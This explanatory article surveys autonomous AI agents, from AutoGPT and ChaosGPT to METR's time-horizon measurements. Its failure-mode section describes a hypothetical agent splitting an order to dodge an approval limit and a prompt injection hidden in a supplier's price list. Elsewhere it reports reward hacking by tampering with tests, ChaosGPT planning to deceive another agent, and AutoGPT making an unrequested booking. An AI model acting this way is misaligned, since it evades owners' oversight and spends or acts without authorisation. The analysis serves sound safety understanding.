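# Autonomous AI agents: long tasks, AI-run companies and the risks of deploying them early

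## What is an autonomous AI agent, and how does it work?

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system in which a language model, a program that reads and writes text, pursues a goal through many steps with little human help. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can also search the web, run code, edit files, send emails or place orders, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. The idea became widely known in spring 2023 with AutoGPT, an open-source program by the developer Toran Bruce Richards. Programmers were the first to adopt agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents built on the company's Claude models and found that nearly half were for software engineering.

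Researchers have not settled on a definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two well-known ones. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines agents by who controls the procedure, a distinction its *Building effective agents* uses to separate them from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps and the model fills in each one, whereas in an agent the model picks the steps. Some companies use the word for both, so a claim about "agents" may concern a system whose steps are fixed in advance. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* later defined agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition on which the company's engineers saw the field converging.

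### The agent loop

The model can only read and write text. The ordinary software around it, called the scaffold or harness, does everything else. The scaffold assembles what the model reads, carries out the actions the model specifies and stores the records.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a statement of what the agent may do, and the user's request. The model replies either with a final message to the user or with a tool call, a short structured request such as "run this command". If the reply is a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, adds the call, its output and any reasoning the model wrote to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call. Developers often add other stopping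 rules, such as a maximum number of passes or a pause for human feedback. Bolin calls everything from the request to the final message a turn, which may contain hundreds of tool calls.

Suppose a small shop tells an agent to keep sparkling water in stock. The agent has tools for reading the stock database, checking suppliers' prices, placing orders and keeping a file of notes. The owner's one rule is that any order above $200 needs approval. The loop might run as follows one Monday.

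1. The prompt contains the goal, the tools, the spending rule and a note from an earlier run: supplier A delivers only on Tuesdays. The model writes that it needs the current stock level and requests a lookup. The scaffold adds the answer, 14 bottles, to the history.
2. The model requests last month's sales. They come to about 12 bottles a day, so the shelf will be empty by Wednesday.
3. The model requests prices. Supplier A charges 60 cents a bottle and supplier B charges 70.
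4. Because of the note, the model can tell that A will deliver in time. It requests an order of 360 bottles from A, for $216. The scaffold compares the sum with the limit, holds the order and asks the owner, who approves it. The scaffold then places the order and adds the confirmation to the history.
5. The model asks to save a new note recording the order and its delivery date.
6. The model writes a final message to the owner. It contains no tool call, and the loop stops.

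The spending rule appears here in both the prompt and the scaffold. The scaffold's version is stronger because it is a check that runs whatever the model writes, while the model may misread or disregard an instruction in the prompt. Real systems combine instructions and checks, sometimes with gaps. For example, Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what commands can reach, covers only the command tool that Codex supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

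Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which the agent's code ran in the same container as its login credentials, so an attacker could steal them just by getting the model to read its own environment. Limiting what the credentials allowed would have helped, but the engineers did not want to rely on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model could not do with them. They moved the credentials to a vault outside the container, and a separate program now fetches them when a tool needs them.

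### Memory and notes

The scaffold sends the entire history on every pass, so the prompt keeps growing. If each pass adds *k* tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the *n*th prompt holds about *nk* tokens, and *n* passes send roughly *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 in total. At 1,000 tokens per pass, the hundredth prompt holds about 100,000 tokens, and the hundred passes together send about five million. Developers can reduce the computation by reusing the work already done on the unchanged beginning of the prompt, but the whole prompt must still fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Accuracy also falls before the window is full. Anthropic describes "context rot", in which a model recalls details less reliably as the text gets longer.

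One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the history as the window fills and the agent continues from the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops redundant tool output. But a summary can omit details that turn out to matter later. If a summary of the shop's history loses the line about Tuesdays, the agent may order from A on a Wednesday and leave the shelf empty for a week. Anthropic therefore also keeps a complete log outside the window, where the agent can reread earlier events.

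The other remedy is notes. The agent writes what it expects to need into a file, and the scaffold brings the file back later. Anthropic has compared long-running agents to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents*, a hostile blog post from flyingpenguin, says that without the metaphor this is a notepad, which is about right as a description of the mechanism. Choosing what to write is hard because an agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, according to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026).

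Anthropic tested agents' note-taking with the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which players collect badges as they advance. According to Yang (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a report for the Chinese site DoNews, the older model Sonnet 3.7 recorded nearly everything, producing 413 note files in 10,000 steps, and won one badge. Fable 5 kept nine files of strategy and confirmed rules and won four badges. Fable 5 is a much stronger model in every respect, so the comparison doesn't show how much the notes helped. In a second, more direct case, an agent wrote down the wrong location for a building, trusted its note and went round in circles until an offline review of the original logs found and corrected the mistake. Outdated notes can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a test that reversed facts after agents had recorded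 them. An agent that only ever added notes scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

### Delegating to other agents

An agent can also hand part of the work to a subagent, which has its own instructions and tools and starts with an empty context window. The shop's agent might send a subagent to compare twenty suppliers. The subagent could read tens of thousands of tokens of price lists and return a summary of one or two thousand, which keeps the full lists out of the lead agent's context window. The lead agent then has to work without any details the summary left out.

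*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the largest recent example, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access, and the team used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. In an earlier attempt at the same theorem, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively.

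This kind of mathematics divides well because a computer can check each piece separately. Anthropic found in 2025 that most programming tasks had fewer independent parts than research did. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several business deployments a single agent frequently did better than a group of specialists, often at lower cost. Hierarchy seems to matter too. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool, with a defined request and a defined answer, but struggle when they work as equals with separate goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user an agent and made the agents share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone.

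### Levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person deciding or approving. Engineers have graded it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the role left to the user. Applied to the shop, the five levels look like this.

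| Level | The owner's role | How the shop restocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner plans the order; the agent looks things up and acts only on command |
| 2 | Collaborator | Owner and agent divide the work, and the owner can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and leads, but asks the owner about preferences, such as a cheaper brand |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs consent, such as an order above $200 |
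| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the owner can read the log and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the model is. A very capable agent that must ask before each step has low autonomy. They also separate autonomy from what an agent's tools let it do. An agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised for weeks and do little damage. Levels 4 and 5 are less distinct than the table suggests, because if a user approves every request without reviewing it, the risk is close to that of an agent that never asks.

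Users tend to give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Anthropic found that newer users turned off approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching the agent and stepping in. The figures are consistent with that interpretation, but they don't measure how closely experienced users watched the turns they didn't interrupt.

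### What "running a company" can mean

According to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, Richards first presented AutoGPT as an AI "designed to autonomously develop and run businesses". By default, though, the program asked its user to approve every step. The term "autonomous AI agent" still covers at least three different arrangements.

The agent may make operating decisions, such as what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, while people choose the business, supply the money and set the rules. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a similar division of labor in office work, where people set the strategy and Claude carries it out.

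A different claim is that the agent manages, which means it assigns work to employees or other agents and handles what they return. An agent can do this on a large scale without much independence. The lead agent in the Fermat experiment had 999 helpers, but researchers had chosen the goal and the 60 statements to prove.

The strongest claim about an AI-run company is that no human makes any decisions. Even level 5 doesn't meet that standard, because an owner who could switch the agent off but doesn't is deciding to let the business continue. To assess a report of an AI-run company, readers need to know who set the goal, who approves the spending and who can switch the agent off.

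### Four kinds of failure

Suppose the shop's owner comes in on Tuesday and finds 3,600 bottles of water instead of 360. This could have four different causes.

- Incompetence: the agent invented a sales figure and ordered on the strength of it.
- Misuse by a person: an employee told the agent to over-order, meaning to sell the surplus privately.
- Manipulation by outsiders: the supplier hid a line in its price list telling any agent that read it to multiply the order by ten, a trick known as prompt injection.
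- Misalignment: the agent, which the owner rates on never running out, bought far more than the shop needed and split the purchase into eleven orders of just under $200, so that none required approval.

According to Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?*, one of the program's weaknesses was that it could "hallucinate", or make up information, and then act on it in later tasks. A more capable model should make fewer such mistakes, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest employee, who would have a better tool to misuse. It may also be quicker to find a gap in an approval rule.

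Incompetence and misalignment are the hardest failures to tell apart from the outcome alone. An agent that split the order might have misunderstood the limit as a cap on single payments. To find out whether the agent did the assigned job badly or reached its target by means nobody had authorised, the owner has to read the log of what it knew and did at each pass. Approval requests may not expose misalignment. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions, and the log would then show that the user had approved every step.

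## What could AutoGPT and the other early agents do?

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and within three weeks two people had published programs that ran it in a loop. Toran Bruce Richards, who led a small company in Edinburgh called Significant Gravitas, put AutoGPT (then spelled Auto-GPT) on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March, according to Kahn's *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023). Yohei Nakajima, an investor in Seattle, released BabyAGI on 2 April. Both wrote ordinary code around models that developers could already rent, rather than training their own. Latent Space put AutoGPT at about 7,300 lines and BabyAGI at fewer than 150.

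Nakajima originally wanted to create a company that ran without people. He had seen users treat ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder", a trend called HustleGPT, and wanted to automate the whole process. After sharing a prototype, he concluded that it worked better as a manager of tasks than as a founder. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, Richards started with the smaller goal of having an agent email him the day's AI news, found that existing models struggled with long-term planning, and built AutoGPT to get around that.

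### How the two programs worked

An AutoGPT user typed in a name, a role and up to five goals. *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* (Weng, 2023) reproduces the prompt that the program built around them. The program ran in cycles of four steps each.

1. The scaffold sent the model the role and goals, a list of 20 commands, some standing rules and as much of the history as would fit.
2. The model filled in a fixed form. It wrote a thought, the reasoning behind it, a short plan, a criticism of its own work and a summary for the user, and then named one command to run.
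3. The scaffold showed this to the user and waited. The user could approve the command, approve the next several in one go, type a correction or quit. In "continuous mode" the scaffold skipped this step.
4. The scaffold ran the command, recorded the result and started again, until the model issued the command for "task complete".

The model had commands to search the web, read and write files, run Python code, start other agents and post tweets. Under its standing rules, it had to decide everything without the user's help and avoid "legal complications". The rules also included a warning that its short-term memory held about 4,000 words, so it should save anything important to a file.

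*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) shows one real step by an agent that a user had asked to build a to-do-list website with Vue, a programming framework. The agent wrote that it should first check for a new version of Vue, gave a reason, listed a three-line plan and asked to run a Google search. Under "criticism", where it was meant to assess itself, it wrote "None". This self-criticism was a weak check because it came from the same model looking at the same text. Self-assessment went badly wrong in a chemistry case Weng describes, where a language model rated GPT-4 and ChemCrow, an agent with 13 specialist chemistry tools, as nearly equal, while human experts found ChemCrow far better.

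Nakajima modeled BabyAGI on his own working day, in which he does the first job on his list, adds new ones as they come up and reorders the list at night. The program, which had no form and no commands, started with an objective and a first task and then cycled through three prompts.

- The execution prompt gave the model the objective, the first task on the list and any relevant earlier results, and the model wrote an answer. The program stored the answer in a vector database, which retrieves texts by similarity of meaning.
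- The creation prompt gave the model that answer and the outstanding tasks, and asked for new tasks that would serve the objective.
- The prioritisation prompt asked the model to put the whole list in order.

Nakajima's first version of BabyAGI "executed" a task only by writing text about it. If told to find a supplier for a shop, it could list plausible suppliers and then give itself the task of comparing their prices, but it could not look up the suppliers or the prices. Other developers soon added web access. None of the program's three prompts told the model to check whether the objective had been met, so the program could keep adding tasks for as long as its owner paid to run it.

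### What people tried, and how well it went

AutoGPT collected 44,000 GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks, in seven days. In mid-April, VentureBeat put the figure at 82,000, more than PyTorch, one of the standard tools for building AI. AutoGPT required some programming skill, so three developers released AgentGPT, a version that ran in a web browser, on 8 April. It had over 280,000 users after nine days, though it could not yet browse the web. These numbers measure curiosity, since starring a project takes almost no effort and is weak evidence that anyone finished a task with it.

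Users posted videos of agents looking for sales leads, researching products, preparing podcasts and writing and testing software. An executive quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023) also listed business plans and meal planning, including ordering the ingredients, among their uses. Jim Fan, a scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought that most of the impressive demonstrations were "heavily cherry-picked" and called AutoGPT just a fun experiment. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's introductory page, warned that AutoGPT might do poorly in real business settings and asked anyone who found otherwise to share the results.

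In The New Atlantis article *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, computer science student Clayton O'Dell describes asking AutoGPT to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the next Friday. When its Google searches failed, the agent rewrote its code to use a different search engine and found restaurants. It then made an unrequested reservation using O'Dell's email address. The article mentions no confirmation from the restaurant, so the agent may have reported a booking it never made. AgentGPT, given the same request, returned a list of restaurants and a website for booking one.

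Anecdotes like this can't show how often AutoGPT succeeded. The best early measurement comes from *GAIA* (2023), a benchmark by Mialon and colleagues. It has 466 questions with short, checkable answers, such as the enrolment figure of a clinical trial, and sorts them into three levels by how many steps and tools they need. Level 1 questions take up to about five steps, level 2 questions take five to ten, and level 3 questions may take any number.

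| Percentage correct | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-4 with tools a person picked | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

AutoGPT's scores amount to about 22 correct answers over the whole set, compared with roughly 20 for GPT-4 without tools. GPT-4 got about 68 when a person picked the tools for each question. The tools clearly helped, but AutoGPT lost most of the benefit by leaving the model to choose among them. It also took an average of 7.6 minutes on level 1 questions, longer than the people did. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's prompts and settings were partly to blame, so the results are stronger evidence against this program than against agents in general.

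### Why runs failed

The most common complaint was that agents got stuck in loops. Xiao collected reports of agents that users left running overnight and found still stuck in the morning. Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, built an agent to research the market for waterproof shoes, but it drifted into researching shoelaces. He told Fast Company Middle East that agents can't tell when they have already done something. This was partly because GPT-4's context window held only 8,192 tokens, about 6,000 words, and the standing instructions used up some of that. Once the record of a failed search had dropped out of the prompt, the model was likely to request the same search again. Saving notes to files helped only if the model later opened them.

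Xiao put more weight on planning. An agent has to break its goal into pieces small enough for the available commands, and GPT-4 often chose the wrong pieces or solved the same one twice, which more memory would not have fixed. Weng wrote that models had difficulty changing a plan when they met an unexpected error. They could also miss the error and carry on from an invented result.

Even a small error rate per step makes failure likely over a long run. If each step goes wrong with probability *p* and the agent never recovers, its chance of getting through *n* steps is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Daniel Jeffries, formerly of the AI company Stability AI, told VentureBeat that AutoGPT failed in its reasoning 15 to 30% of the time. It is unclear whether he meant single steps or whole runs. If he meant steps, even at 15% only about one 50-step run in 3,400 would finish without an error. With an error rate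 of 1%, about 61% would. Real agents sometimes recovered, as O'Dell's did when its searches failed, so the formula underestimates their chance of success. But it explains why a model that gave impressive single replies could still be very unreliable on a task that took fifty steps.

### What a run cost

Failed runs still cost money, because OpenAI charged for every call to the model. Xiao worked out the price of a 50-step run, which he considered normal for a small task. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of reply. Those rates match both the launch-day report *OpenAI Debuts GPT-4 Multi-Modal Generative AI Model With a Sense of Humor* (2023) and the company's own page for the model, OpenAI's *GPT-4*. Xiao assumed that every step used 8,000 tokens, 6,400 of them prompt and 1,600 reply:

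- one step: 6.4 × $0.03 + 1.6 × $0.06 = $0.288
- fifty steps: 50 × $0.288 = $14.40

Xiao's arithmetic is right, but the assumption behind it is somewhat high. The reply in Xiao's Vue example is little more than 100 words long. With 3,000 tokens of prompt and 300 of reply, a step costs 10.8 cents and the run costs $5.40. O'Dell spent less than 20 cents in a couple of hours, which is less than the cost of one step by Xiao's estimate, so most of that work probably ran on a cheaper model.

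Xiao also objected to the cost because AutoGPT couldn't save a successful run as a reusable procedure, a problem that would remain whatever the price. A user who had paid for a Christmas recipe and then wanted one for Thanksgiving had to pay again for the agent to work out how to find recipes from scratch.

### ChaosGPT

In early April 2023 an anonymous user gave a modified AutoGPT the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and five goals: to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos, control people through manipulation and attain immortality. The user called it ChaosGPT, switched on continuous mode and posted a video of the run. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, the weaker predecessor of GPT-4.

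ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and learned about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It started a second agent to continue the research, but that agent replied that it was concerned only with peace. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, ChaosGPT then planned to deceive the second agent into ignoring its programming, but this failed and it went back to searching Google. It also posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers, one about the bomb and one calling for the elimination of humanity.

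In the previous section's terms, this was misuse by a person. The agent pursued the goals its user had typed in, and its plan to deceive the helper fitted the manipulative character the user had assigned to it. Oddly, ChaosGPT decided to keep its manipulation legal, most likely because of AutoGPT's standing rule about legal complications, which the user seems to have left in the prompt. The AutoGPT prompt contained no instruction to be peaceful, so the helper's refusal must have come from OpenAI's training of the model, though the same training had not stopped GPT-3.5 from accepting the main role.

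Vice found the episode funny. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* agreed that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to do harm, but described the episode as an example of the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each take a dangerous action alone, the most reckless of them decides for everyone. If one user in 100,000 would give a capable agent a goal like ChaosGPT's, the chance that at least one of AgentGPT's 280,000 users would do so is about 94%.

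### The safety argument in 2023

Most people who worried about these programs did not think AutoGPT itself was dangerous. The Center for AI Safety noted that agents planned badly and repeated their mistakes, but it objected that they limited human oversight and were therefore a step towards the dangerous deployment of autonomous AI. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was a large bill from OpenAI, but that it was easy to imagine agents becoming difficult to control. One participant in *Auto GPT open sourced disaster*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, was unsure whether the program was dangerous at all and worried more that somebody tinkering with it would stumble onto something that was.

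Some people also argued that such agents might be good news. A participant in the same LessWrong thread suggested that clumsy agents would first cause a small, visible disaster that made governments take the larger risk seriously. A commenter on *On AutoGPT*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, pointed out that the goals were written in plain English. An owner could tell an agent to make money and also to check before doing anything that might hurt someone, and GPT-4 was good at balancing such instructions. The commenter acknowledged that this didn't settle whether the written goals captured what people wanted, or whether an agent would keep to them over time. ChaosGPT's respect for the law supports the idea only mildly, because the agent had no opportunity to do anything seriously illegal.

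The two camps disagreed about how long the weakness would last. Those who dismissed AutoGPT were right about the program they had tested, but its incompetence came mostly from the model, which a developer could replace with a better one while changing little else. The approval step was part of the scaffold, so any habit of running agents unattended would carry over to the better model. A single command turned on continuous mode, which AutoGPT's documentation already warned might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

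### From experiment to product, 2024 to 2026

In April 2023 it was reasonable to expect better prompts and scaffolds to fix these failures. Latent Space judged that clever prompting was beating attempts to train models specifically to use tools. But training helped in an early experiment. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested AutoGPT-style agents on a simulated shopping site and text-based household tasks, and found that they did significantly better when a second model, trained on examples of those tasks, suggested what to do next.

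Over the following years, developers built that kind of training into the main model, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts a multi-step task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. Suppose a model tries to repair the same bug ten times and the software's tests pass in three of them. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.3. In a common version of the method, training makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and every action in a failed one less likely, in proportion to 0.3. An attempt that gets stuck in a loop scores 0, so looping becomes rarer. An attempt that runs into an error and works around it can still score 1, so recovery becomes more common. Both changes address what AutoGPT lacked. But an attempt that passes the tests by tampering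 with them also scores 1, so the same training can make agents both more competent and more inclined to take unauthorised shortcuts.

Models also learned to request tools reliably after developers trained them to write tool calls in a standard format. AutoGPT had to describe its commands in the prompt and rely on the model to reply in the right format, and Weng observed that much of the program's code only interpreted the replies. Context windows grew as well, from GPT-4's 8,192 tokens to between 200,000 and a million in leading models by 2025. At 1,000 tokens a step, GPT-4's window was full after eight steps, while a 200,000-token window holds about 200 steps.

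OpenAI released its first major agent products in early 2025. Operator, released in January, used a model trained partly by reinforcement learning to click buttons and fill in forms on websites. Deep Research followed in February and spent up to half an hour browsing before it wrote a report with references. Programming proved to be the most productive area for agents, because software comes with automatic tests that supply the scores reinforcement learning needs, and a programmer can inspect and undo an agent's changes. In 2023 the AutoGPT project had advertised that it could "self-improve" its own code, a claim few took literally. In February 2026 OpenAI described a new programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as instrumental in its own creation.

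Scores on the GAIA questions show roughly how much agents have improved. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 64.8% for an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, compared with just under 5% overall for AutoGPT. The newer test used only the 165 questions whose answers are public, and some of those may have been in the training data, so part of the gain may come from memorisation. GPT-4.1 scored about 50% in each of two different scaffolds, whereas replacing it with Claude Opus 4 in one of them added 15 points. This single comparison is consistent with the view that better models contributed more to the gain than better scaffolds. No experiment has separated the effects of training, tool use and longer context, which all arrived over the same few years.

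AutoGPT survived as a company and raised $12 million in October 2023. *Toran Bruce Richards*, a profile on AutoGPT's website, still lists Richards as chief executive. In September 2024 the company introduced the AutoGPT Platform, on which customers build and run their own agents, and two months later it added "Agent Blocks" for combining specialised agents into workflows. The platform is more structured than a single program that takes five goals and works on them unsupervised. *BabyAGI*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software, records that Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024. He gave the name to a newer framework.

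## How long a task can an agent finish on its own?

AutoGPT often got stuck in a loop within fifty steps. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents finished a mathematical proof after working on it for eleven days. But running time alone is a poor measure of ability, because an agent stuck in a loop can also run for eleven days. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, instead grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It then estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

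### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. A program scores each result.

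1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. If nobody has finished the task, a researcher estimates its length.
2. The agent attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. An agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program by a route that defeats the purpose of the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its estimates, reviewers therefore check suspicious runs for reward hacking and rescore them if necessary.
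3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of task length.

The curve is a logistic function, which can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *p*(*t*) is the agent's chance of success. The fit chooses *h* and *β* for each agent. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon, while *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*, which is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*). For 80% this comes to *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

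A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

### The latest estimates

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and its o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019.

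Recent growth has been faster. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought such forecasts were much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. The horizon had grown from o3's 110 minutes to 12 hours in about ten months, doubling roughly every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the same doubling time for METR's chart. At that pace, the horizon would reach a working month, or 167 hours, during 2027. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029.

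These numbers are much less certain than the smooth curve makes them look. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks long enough to test it. Of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR has timed humans on only five. In May 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the model reached the limit of what the tasks can measure. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so METR gives no exact figures above 16 hours, The Decoder reported.

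An analysis by METR's Alexander Barry (2026) shows how fragile the estimates for the most capable models have become. When Barry changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better. Removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

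The human times are also noisy. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that correcting for the noise might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, with a range of 0 to 60%. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for the failures too raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. Kwa and colleagues had anticipated this pattern because if the tasks are unusually easy or hard for AI, all the models' horizons shift together, which leaves the slope of the trend largely unchanged.

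Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with length beyond 30 hours, where METR's old tasks stopped.

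METR has begun to replace the old scale, whose tasks are no longer hard enough. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. According to Newsroom America, it adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones.

### Why reliability lags

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and agents can only complete much shorter tasks dependably. Small errors compound, as they did in AutoGPT's runs. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time and the agent can't repair a mistake, the whole run has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of success. That chance drops below half after 69 steps. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the agent completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, and its chance of success stays above half for about 690 steps. Cutting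 the error rate by a factor of ten makes the horizon about ten times longer, so a small improvement in the reliability of each step can greatly extend what an agent can finish.

Toby Ord, a philosopher, turned this reasoning into a model of METR's results in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same risk of fatal error in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance:

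*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The 50% horizon *h* is the half-life. An agent with an eight-hour half-life that has completed the first eight hours of a task has a 50% chance of completing the next eight. The horizon at success rate *p* is *h* × log₂(1/*p*). For this agent, the 80% horizon is 8 × 0.322 hours, or about 2.6 hours, and the 99% horizon is 8 × 0.0145 hours, or about 7 minutes.

METR's measurements don't quite fit Ord's model, under which the 80% horizon should be 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a factor of four to six. Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of constant risk using a Weibull curve, a standard tool for survival data that lets the risk change over time. With the same half-life, the formula becomes *p*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*). This is Ord's model if *κ* is 1, and the risk falls as the task goes on if *κ* is below 1. *The Half-Life Tax*,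 an interactive model built on Hamilton's results, gives *κ* as roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AI models and 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours. It uses *κ* = 0.7 and *β* = 0.86. Each value makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues measured.

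| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 16-hour task | Success on a 32-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (Ord) | 7 minutes | 2.6 hours | 25% | 6% |
| Falling risk (Weibull) | 1 minute | 1.6 hours | 32% | 16% |
| Logistic (METR) | 2 minutes | 1.6 hours | 36% | 23% |

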